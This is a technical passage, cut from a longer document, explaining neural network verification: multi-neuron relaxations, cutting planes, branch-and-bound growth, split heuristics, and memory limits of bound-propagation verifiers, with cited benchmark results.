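- 2x₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, because x₁ ≤ 1

The two triangle lines add up to x₁ + 2, and the joint constraint lowers this bound by 1, to x₁ + 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, f is at most 2, which is its exact maximum. The lower bound on the margin for f ≤ 2.5 therefore rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting.

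In terms of z₁ and z₂, this constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1. The verifier could not find it from the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, because those ranges allow both to equal 2 at once. The two outputs would then add up to 4, but the constraint allows only 3. The constraint holds because z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ also stay between −2 and 2. A verifier has to compute extra ranges like these for every group of neurons it treats together.

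Joint constraints can prove properties that the stronger single-neuron inequalities can't. Subtracting x₁ from the four expressions shows that f − x₁ is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds 1, and the joint constraint gives exactly this bound. The single-neuron inequalities and the triangles both allow the two outputs to be 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where f − x₁ would be 2. For the true property f − x₁ ≤ 1.5, both of these relaxations therefore give a root bound of −0.5.

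Grouping neurons can fail to tighten the relaxation. The maximum of two inputs, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has only one unstable neuron. The grouping method of Singh and colleagues has no second unstable neuron to add to the group, so it reduces to the triangle relaxation, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. A constraint that involves x₁ and x₂ individually is exact.

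Large networks have far too many groups of neurons to treat them all. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore choose only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They adapt the score that branch and bound uses to find the neurons most worth splitting. They bound sums and differences of the chosen neurons' outputs, adjusted for their inputs. This takes 4 constraints for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stop at three. To tighten each constraint, they compute it separately for every combination of active and inactive neurons in the group and keep the weakest result, which holds for all of them.

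They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The baseline was DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. They also tested a version of their method that builds constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. All three methods changed only the bounds that Marabou computes before it starts splitting.

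| Networks | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with a few neurons | Solved with nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear activations | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| Sigmoid, or products and softmax | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The version with the most constraints left 250 queries unsolved, compared with 142 for DeepPoly. Shmuel and Katz attribute this to its running time. The exception was a network with products and softmax, where it solved all 36 queries and the selective version solved 29. It took an average of 6,485 seconds per solved query on that network, compared with 54 for the selective version. Every run used Marabou, so the results don't show how the method would compare with faster verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

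### Cutting planes

Cutting planes, or cuts, come from mixed-integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network can be written in this form by giving each unstable neuron an indicator s that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The upper constraints on the output become y ≤ us and y ≤ z − l(1 − s). If s can take any value from 0 to 1, the result is the triangle relaxation again. A cut is an extra linear inequality that holds whenever every s is 0 or 1 but rules out some fractional solutions. It can involve neurons from any layer.

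General-purpose solvers are good at finding cuts but slow at the rest of a verifier's work. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which uses a commercial solver only to find cuts. The solver runs on the CPU with its own splitting turned off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and picks up new cuts as they arrive. Bound propagation gives each cut a multiplier and tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent along with the α's, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program.

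GCP-CROWN settled every query on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. β-CROWN, the same search without cuts, timed out on 3%, 2% and 0% of the queries respectively. On the first network, cuts reduced the average time from 118 seconds to 4, and the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600. On the harder oval21 benchmark, the attack found no counterexample for 27 of the 30 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 11 of those 27 in the 2021 competition, and GCP-CROWN proved 23. The gain was smaller on 72 queries for residual networks, from 58 proofs to 63.

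When the network is large, the solver may return no cuts before the timeout, according to Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the verifier's search instead. When the verifier proves the property in one subproblem, any counterexample must have a different combination of active and inactive neurons from the one fixed in that subproblem, and a cut can apply this constraint to the whole problem.

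In the two-neuron network, for example, f = 2x₁ when both neurons are active. This is at most 2, so f ≤ 2.5 holds in that case. Any counterexample must therefore have at least one inactive neuron, which gives the cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1. Since u = 2 for both neurons, y₁ ≤ 2s₁ and y₂ ≤ 2s₂, so f ≤ 2(s₁ + s₂) ≤ 2 under the cut. Closing one subproblem and adding its cut is therefore enough to prove the property for all inputs.

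If the closed subproblem fixes p neurons as active and some others as inactive, the cut requires the sum of the active neurons' indicators minus the sum of the inactive ones' to be at most p − 1. A cut from a subproblem deep in the search involves many neurons and rules out little. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that the proof did not need. It also searches several shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts that involve few neurons. Zhou and colleagues report hundreds of useful cuts per search and more solved instances across many benchmarks, including large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that solver-generated cuts could not handle.

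### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation describes a ReLU by the quadratic conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, then replaces every product of two variables with a new variable. The new variables form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This convex condition links neurons in the same layer that the triangle relaxation would treat separately. Salman and colleagues note that neither relaxation is always tighter. For example, the triangle relaxation is tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

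Zhang and colleagues compared a semidefinite verifier, SDP-FO, with several others on networks that are hard to verify. PRIMA uses joint constraints on groups of neurons. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN also split the problem. The table gives the share of images verified and the average time per image. The last column gives the share of images that survived the attack.

| Network | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Survived attack |
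|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 44.5% (136 s) | 70.5% (21 s) | 72.0% (20 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 39.6% (over 25 h) | 41.5% (5 s) | 44.0% (6 s) | 48.5% (10 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 32.8% (over 25 h) | 38.0% (344 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 48.5% (58 s) | 65.0% |

SDP-FO verified fewer images than PRIMA on all three networks and took at least hundreds of times as long. β-CROWN used plain triangles but did better than both because it could split. The comparison has no baseline that uses triangles without splitting, so it doesn't show how much SDP-FO or PRIMA gains over triangles alone. GCP-CROWN, which combines cuts with splitting, left between 1.5% and 4.5% of images undecided on the first two networks, but still left 16.5% undecided on CNN-B.

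### What a relaxation can bound exactly

These methods all leave some true properties unproved at the root. Several theorems address whether a better relaxation could avoid this altogether, but each holds only under certain conditions.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* asks which continuous piecewise-linear functions have at least one ReLU network that a relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs. For functions of one input, the answers are fairly encouraging:

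- Interval bounds are enough for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for some convex ones, such as |x|.
- CROWN's lines and the triangle are enough for every convex function too. The triangle is exact for exponentially many more networks than CROWN with fixed slopes.
- Joint constraints on a whole layer are enough for every function, using a network with one hidden layer.

The triangle relaxation already fails on the maximum function of two inputs. The paper leaves open whether the triangle relaxation can handle every function of one input.

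Mao and colleagues then considered the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the smallest convex set around each layer's behaviour, treating all neurons jointly and with no limit on computation. They proved that for any region and any size of error, there is a ReLU network on which even this relaxation is wrong by at least that much.

In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through one layer with outputs u₁ and u₂. The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the layer can produce. A convex relaxation of the layer's outputs that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the result is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove that point, so a verifier using this relaxation cannot prove even that the output is at least 0.5.

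Treating several layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues proved the same result for relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers at once, as long as the fraction is below one. Inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged separates the two parts of the network that the relaxation would have to consider together. The result, which also extends to sigmoid and tanh, means that every such relaxation fails on some networks, though not necessarily all.

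Any ReLU network has an equivalent network that the layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. But the construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum on that region, so building it requires already knowing the exact bounds. The same clipping would make even interval bounds exact there.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier must combine relaxation with something else, such as branch and bound. Tighter relaxations can still help branch and bound. They proved that their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation that splits until every neuron is stable, and that it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The practical difficulty is that each subproblem takes more computation. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A, MN-BaB, which adds multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound, verified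 42.5% of images in an average of 68 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 44.0% in 6 seconds using the triangle relaxation alone.

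## Why branch and bound runs out of time

Branch and bound can prove properties that a relaxation alone cannot, because each split tightens the relaxation. But the number of subproblems can double with every neuron the verifier has to split, so a search can exceed any practical time limit even when the property holds by a wide margin.

### The search step by step

At each step, the verifier takes an undecided subproblem from its list, chooses a neuron or an input to split, and bounds both halves. It discards any half it has proved and adds the rest to the list. The subproblems form a tree, with the original query at the root and the halves of each split subproblem directly below it. The proof is finished when every leaf, meaning every subproblem that has not been split, has a non-negative bound.

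In the two-neuron example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the root bound is f ≤ 3, which is too weak to prove f ≤ 2.5. The verifier might then split the first neuron.

- If the neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and the other output is at most 2. Then f ≤ 2, which settles this case.
- If the neuron is active, its output is x₁ + x₂. Adding the second neuron's upper line gives f ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

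When the first neuron is active, the bound is no better than at the root. At (1, 1) that neuron's input is 2, the end of its range, where its upper line was already exact. All the error there comes from the second neuron, so the verifier splits it next. Now f equals x₁ + x₂ if the second neuron is inactive and 2x₁ if it is active. Both are at most 2, so the proof is complete with three leaves.

### How the number of cases grows

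With k unstable neurons, the tree can have up to 2ᵏ leaves. The proof of f ≤ 2.5 used three of the possible four, because one half needed no second split. The property f − x₁ ≤ 1.5 is also true, but proving it takes all four. Whichever neuron the verifier splits first, the relaxation still allows f − x₁ to reach 2 in both halves, so both must be split again.

The growth is easier to see in the network that sums 100 copies of the pair. Its true maximum is 200, and its root bound is 300. Lowering one copy's bound from 3 to 2 takes three leaves, as above. To prove f ≤ 290, the verifier has to lower the bounds of ten copies in every leaf, which takes 3¹⁰ leaves.

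For a sense of speed, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, report that α,β-CROWN went through 7.2 million subproblems in 281 seconds on ACAS Xu, or about 25,000 a second. At that rate, the search would take:

| Property | Copies to bring down | Leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 299 | 1 | 3 | under a millisecond |
| f ≤ 290 | 10 | 59,049 | 5 seconds |
| f ≤ 280 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 3 days |
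| f ≤ 270 | 30 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 500 years |

All four properties hold with a margin of at least 70. Each extra copy triples the work, so a machine ten times as fast could lower the bounds of only about two more copies in the same time. A tighter relaxation helps far more here. The joint constraint from the previous section, y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, lowers every copy's bound to 2 at the root, so no search is needed.

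### NP-hardness

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that neural network verification is NP-hard, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and for simple specifications.

They also re-examined the claim that the problem is NP-complete, which requires a short certificate for every counterexample as well as a proof of hardness. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which could in principle take too many digits to write down. An expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), bounds the size of these numbers, which the earlier argument did not do. It also proves hardness for networks with only ReLU activations.

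The hardness proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. One neuron can check a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the outputs of such neurons counts the unsatisfied clauses. Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so the network's output can be 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one.

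This applies to the worst case, and many queries of this kind are easy in practice. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains networks built from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100 in 2026. NNV and its Python counterpart, n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties.

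### Why most trees stay small

Real trees are usually far smaller than the worst case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes for α,β-CROWN between 163 and 2,535 subproblems on five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A full tree for just 11 unstable neurons would have 4,095 subproblems.

Branch and bound can verify a property without splitting every unstable neuron, partly because the lower bound on the margin only has to reach zero. Neurons that are barely unstable, or that have little effect on the margin, can stay unsplit. Fixing one neuron's sign can also narrow the ranges of others and make some of them stable.

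Many combinations of signs are also impossible. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron changes sign along a straight line. Fifty such lines cut the plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so at most 1,276 of the roughly 10¹⁵ sign combinations can occur.

Bounds also tend to rise steadily down the tree. Ren and colleagues found that the bound after a split was at least as high as before in 96.6% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the network. It can fall because α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes separately for each subproblem. The team used this regularity to split several neurons at once and skip some intermediate subproblems, which reduced average running time by 17% to 30%. Skipping can save at most about half the work, because a tree with n leaves has only n − 1 other subproblems.

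Some queries time out even with generous time limits. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It timed out on 2,994 queries (5%), with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input region instead of fixing a neuron's sign. In the two-neuron example, splitting the square at x₁ = 0 gives f ≤ 1.33 in the left half and f ≤ 2.67 in the right half. Splitting the right half at x₂ = 0 gives f ≤ 2.5 in both parts, which is just enough to prove the property. This proof also has three leaves, but it would have four if the verifier split on x₂ first.

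The two methods differ more when the property is tighter. Splitting neurons proves f ≤ 2.1 with the same three leaves, since each has a bound of 2. With input cuts, a square of side h in the corner at (1, 1) has the bound f ≤ 2 + h/2, because the second neuron stays unstable there however small the square is. Proving f ≤ 2.1 therefore requires squares with sides of at most 0.2 in that corner, and no finite number of cuts would prove f ≤ 2.

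With input splitting, every piece is still a box, so ordinary bound propagation works without extra constraints. Input splitting also works for any activation function, and a single cut can narrow the range of every neuron. The amount of work depends on the number of inputs. Halving every side of the region produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a tool that offers both input and ReLU splitting, and reports that input splitting was effective in low dimensions while ReLU splitting was necessary in high ones.

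Between these extremes, either method can prove more instances. *SoundnessBench* includes small convolutional networks with 25 or 75 inputs, and compares neuron splitting with input splitting in α,β-CROWN on instances without a planted counterexample. Neuron splitting proved 45% of instances for networks with one convolutional layer and 32.5% for networks with two, compared with 35% and 27.5% for input splitting. With three layers, input splitting was slightly ahead, at 20% against 17.5%.

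### Choosing what to split

A wasted split near the root adds a lot of work, because the verifier then has to solve the rest of the problem in both halves. Trying every neuron before each split would also take too long, so verifiers use quick estimates. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist neurons, then computes bounds for splitting each one.

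Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go a step further in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulating two levels of splits for each candidate. They do this only near the root, then return to a rule that needs less computation. In Marabou, they score a split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of neurons that become stable in its two halves. A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while a split that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because a lopsided split leaves one half almost as hard as before.

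Lookahead helped most on NAP, a benchmark of 235 properties based on patterns of neuron activity. Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 of them without lookahead and 47 with it. Changing one depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved with lookahead to 36. On four MNIST networks with 500 queries each, the effect of lookahead ranged from three fewer solved queries to eleven more.

α,β-CROWN already used FSB, so it had less to gain. Lookahead solved at most one more query per benchmark, although it was 15% to 24% faster on average for true properties that needed branch and bound. The simulation itself also takes time. One easy query went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

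### Closing subproblems sooner

A split adds an inequality, such as z ≤ 0 for an inactive neuron. Early bound propagation methods used the split to make that neuron's output exact but ignored the inequality everywhere else. Suppose one neuron has input z and another has input z − 1. The first cannot be inactive while the second is active, because that would require z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 1. A verifier that ignores the inequalities still computes bounds for this impossible case and may keep splitting it.

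β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds each inequality to the lower bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In this case the added terms are βz and −β(z − 1). Neither can be positive when its inequality holds, so the result is still a valid lower bound. But the two terms add up to β, which the verifier can raise until the bound is positive and it can discard the case. Linear programming solvers handle such inequalities too, but much more slowly. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that use those solvers.

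Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, also uses inequalities from the bounds themselves. The root bound on the margin for f ≤ 2.5 was 0.5 − x₁, which is negative only where x₁ is greater than 0.5, so it already proves the property for three quarters of the square. The verifier can shrink the region to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and recompute the bounds. Both neurons' inputs now range from −0.5 to 2, and their upper lines add up to 1.6x₁ + 0.8. This sum is at most 2.4, so clipping proves the property without a split.

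The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, as in this example. Complete clipping also uses the inequalities directly to tighten the ranges of individual neurons, which takes more computation. Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on ACAS Xu, lsnc (the stability of neural network controllers) and NN4Sys (networks used in computer systems).

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Seconds, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
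|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 99 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 151 | 169 |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

A smaller branch-and-bound tree does not always shorten the run. Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on lsnc by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On NN4Sys it halved the number of subproblems and still took almost twice as long. It produced one more proof on ACAS Xu and no additional proofs on the other two benchmarks.

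Clipping made a bigger difference on queries that the verifier could not finish without it. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a similar task over a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours. Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons. On 200 CIFAR-100 queries, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN, and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS cuts.

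A verifier can also reuse work from earlier queries. For example, a user looking for the largest safe change to an image may verify the same network on regions of different sizes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores each combination of neuron signs that Marabou has ruled out. A combination with no counterexample in one region also has none in any smaller region inside it. A SAT solver, a program for logic problems like 3-SAT, checks new subproblems against the stored combinations and can discard a subproblem or work out the signs of more neurons. This made series of queries up to 1.9 times as fast, but the first query in a series has nothing to reuse.

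### Equivalent networks with more unstable neurons

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from 0 to 4 is stable and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows this expression to be as high as 3, while it gives exactly 2 for the original neuron.

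ReLUSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites networks in order to make stable neurons unstable. Its 2026 competition benchmark combines original queries from four older benchmarks with rewritten versions, which have three times as long to run. Of the 120 properties, 96 are true and 24 are false. The competition's top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 120. The results for five others, from Ladner and colleagues, were:

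| Tool | True properties proved (of 96) | Counterexamples found (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

Each of these tools found every counterexample but left some true properties unproved. Rewriting leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a counterexample for the original also works for the rewritten version. But it loosens the bounds, which makes proofs harder. The published totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how many proofs each tool missed because of the rewriting.

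### When the property is false

If a property is false, at least one subproblem contains a counterexample. The margin's true minimum there is negative, so any sound lower bound is negative too, and the verifier cannot prove that subproblem even if it proves all the others. To finish, it must find the counterexample with an attack or keep splitting until every neuron is stable and it can compute the minimum exactly. Tighter bounds help only indirectly, by leaving a smaller region to search.

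*SoundnessBench* is designed to make that search hard. Its networks are trained to misclassify chosen inputs by only a small margin and to resist attacks elsewhere in the region. For two networks, the paper reports an average distance of less than 0.001 between a planted counterexample and a correctly classified input, in regions 0.4 and 1 wide. The benchmark keeps only counterexamples that neither a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second suite of attacks could find.

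The team ran four verifiers in seven configurations, with 100 seconds per query. None found any of the 72 counterexamples in the tanh networks, the transformers or the networks with two convolutional layers. The highest success rate was 65%, for α,β-CROWN with input splitting on sigmoid networks. But that figure averages the rates for two networks, one with a single planted counterexample and one with ten, and the verifier found only four of the eleven.

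The benchmark also includes queries without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false. For networks with one convolutional layer, 36 queries had a planted counterexample and 40 didn't. α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 18 of the 40 and found none of the 36 counterexamples. So at least 36 of its 58 unknown verdicts were for false properties, even though strong attacks had found no counterexamples to them.

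The benchmark is mainly meant to catch false proofs. It exposed a bug in how a library shared by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT handled average pooling. The bug had caused both tools to report some of the false properties as proved.

The competition has used its own versions of the benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the properties in the 2025 version were false, but the 2026 version also included true ones. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. PyRAT proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN, so the difference between their results came entirely from the search for counterexamples.

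## How verifiers run out of memory

A verifier can run out of memory in two ways. Before the first split, bound propagation may need matrices far larger than the network's weights. Later, during branch and bound, the undecided subproblems may need more memory than the machine has.

### Before the first split

CROWN-style bound propagation rewrites each neuron it is bounding as a weighted sum of the neurons in an earlier layer. In the notation of *Certified but Private* (2026), the coefficients form a matrix with one row per neuron being bounded and one column per neuron in the earlier layer.

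Suppose both layers have 65,536 neurons, as in a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32. The matrix then has about 4.3 billion entries and, at 4 bytes each, takes up 17 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card. But *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes each step backwards as a matrix multiplication that turns the current matrix into the next one, and the verifier has to hold both during the step. Two matrices of this size need 34 GB, so the run fails.

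Verifying a network takes much more memory than training it. Müller and colleagues point out that training works backwards from a single number, the loss, while a verifier starts again from each layer to bound every neuron in it. The image classifier VGG-16, one of the competition's benchmarks, has 138 million parameters, which take about 0.55 GB. Its first two convolutional layers have 3.2 million neurons each, and a full matrix linking them would take 41 TB.

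### Storing less of the matrix

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so most entries in its row are zero. The window widens with each step back. If it is W neurons wide, and the next filters are f wide and move s neurons at a time, its new width is (W − 1)s + f. For the layer of 65,536 neurons, with filters 3 wide that move one neuron at a time, the matrix grows as follows:

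| Layers back | Window | Coefficients per neuron | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 0.42 GB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 7.4 GB |

After 16 layers the window is wider than the layer itself and the saving is gone.

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, a verifier that stores only these windows. On their 16 GB card, an existing implementation of CROWN ran out of memory on most of their 16 networks. GPUPoly could prove robustness for a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds, even though it stores every coefficient as an interval to allow for rounding errors, which doubles the memory it needs.

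α,β-CROWN has a similar option. According to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the verifier's settings for MATLAB users, the default "patches" mode is efficient but may not support every architecture. The alternative, "matrix", is slower and supports more. A network that needs "matrix" mode therefore loses the saving.

Stable neurons don't need a row, because their linear bounds are already exact. Luna, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), first computes interval bounds, which take little compute, and starts a backward pass from a layer only if some of its neurons are still unstable. GPUPoly also rechecks the bounds during the pass and drops the rows of neurons that have become stable. If 10% of the 65,536 neurons are unstable, keeping only their rows shrinks the matrix from 17 GB to 1.7 GB.

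Memory use depends on the property as well as the network. The VGG-16 benchmark includes properties that allow a single pixel to change and others that allow all 150,528 input values to change. A single pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, while changing the whole image can make far more of them unstable. A verifier may handle a small input region but run out of memory on a larger one with the same network.

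The rows are independent, so a verifier can also compute them in batches. With 8,192 rows at a time, the 17 GB matrix becomes eight pieces of 2.1 GB. The bounds stay the same, but the run may take longer. α,β-CROWN has a setting for the batch size, but the default is a billion rows, so in practice it doesn't divide the work unless the user lowers the number. A separate setting limits how many wrong classes it handles together when it optimises slopes. The default is 32, so a classifier with 200 classes needs seven batches.

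The cheapest approach is to skip the backward passes for hidden layers and use interval bounds there. Only the pass from the output remains, and a classifier with ten classes needs just ten rows. This method, CROWN-IBP, gives looser bounds. Müller and colleagues compared it with GPUPoly, whose bounds are as tight as full CROWN's, on handwritten digits:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Images tested | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
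|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSuper | 88,000 | Normal | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| ConvBig | 48,000 | For provable robustness | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| IBP_large_0.4 | 176,000 | With CROWN-IBP itself | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |

On the normally trained network, CROWN-IBP ran without a memory error but proved nothing. It did almost as well as GPUPoly only on a network whose training had already made the bounds tight.

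### Sharing slopes

Optimising the lower lines of unstable neurons also takes a lot of memory, because α-CROWN can use a different slope α for each neuron for every later neuron it bounds. With 65,536 unstable neurons in each of two layers, that adds another 4.3 billion numbers.

auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, can save memory by using the same slopes for all the neurons being bounded in one layer. In the example, this reduces 4.3 billion slopes to 65,536. The library's *Bound Options* documentation recommends this setting, `use_shared_alpha`, for very large models, "at a cost of slightly looser bound".

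Sharing one slope across later neurons can loosen their bounds. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and two later neurons have inputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x. Neither input can be negative, so both neurons are stable. With the lower line ReLU(x) ≥ αx, the verifier's lower bounds are −α for the first and −(1 − α) for the second. If each neuron has its own slope, the verifier can set α to 0 for the first and 1 for the second, making both bounds exactly 0. With a shared slope, at least one bound is negative, so the verifier treats a stable neuron as unstable. Sharing slopes may therefore avoid a memory error but leave the root bound slightly below zero.

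Sharing slopes can still make sense for small networks if branch and bound can make up for the looser bounds. The settings that α,β-CROWN's developers provide for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks reproduces, share slopes and bound 1,000 subproblems at a time.

### Using two cards

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested how much a second graphics card helps. They adapted auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN to use two methods for training large models, and ran them on two 48 GB cards.

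Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the cards, while fully sharded data parallelism divides only the weights. Under the second method, each card collects the missing part of a layer's weights just before it needs them and frees the full matrix right after.

| Network and task | Divided between cards | Peak on one card | Peak per card with two |
|---|---|---|---|
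| One hidden layer of 262,144, CROWN | Weights and coefficients | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 8,192, CROWN | Weights | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of 4,096, CROWN | Weights | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256, branch and bound | Weights | 1.537 GB | 1.541 GB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-large, α-CROWN | Weights | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

Tensor parallelism halved peak memory use, but its bounds got looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for neurons inside the divided parts of the network to avoid constant communication between the cards. The resulting bounds matched the single-card bounds on a two-layer MNIST network, but differed by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and up to 792 on a six-layer one. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they are very unlikely to prove anything.

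Dividing only the weights between two cards left every bound unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on the wide networks. Each additional card would save less. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's approximation, a network with d layers of width h needs to store (d + C)h² numbers on one card, where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. With P cards, each stores (d/P + 1 + C)h². If d is 4 and C is 2, the requirement falls from 6h² on one card to 5h² on each of two, and stays above 3h² however many cards are used. The formula is rough, since it predicts savings of 12% to 21% for four layers, but they measured 34%. They did not test more than two cards.

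In the last two rows of the table, the second card saved no memory because the weights were a tiny part of the total. The MNIST network has 1.5 MB of weights and about 1.5 GB of slopes. ResNet-large has 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between cards, which they have not yet done.

### Batch size

During branch and bound, the verifier keeps a separate set of slopes for each subproblem it is bounding, so memory use depends heavily on how many it handles at once. On the MNIST network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds with two batch sizes on one card:

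| Batch size | Subproblems in ten rounds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB |

Each extra subproblem in the batch adds about 0.37 MB of memory use. The smaller batch uses 86% less memory, but the verifier needs eight times as many rounds to cover the same number of subproblems. Smaller rounds are quicker only up to a point, because a graphics processor is most efficient when it has enough work to fill it. Lowering the batch size can therefore replace a memory error with a timeout.

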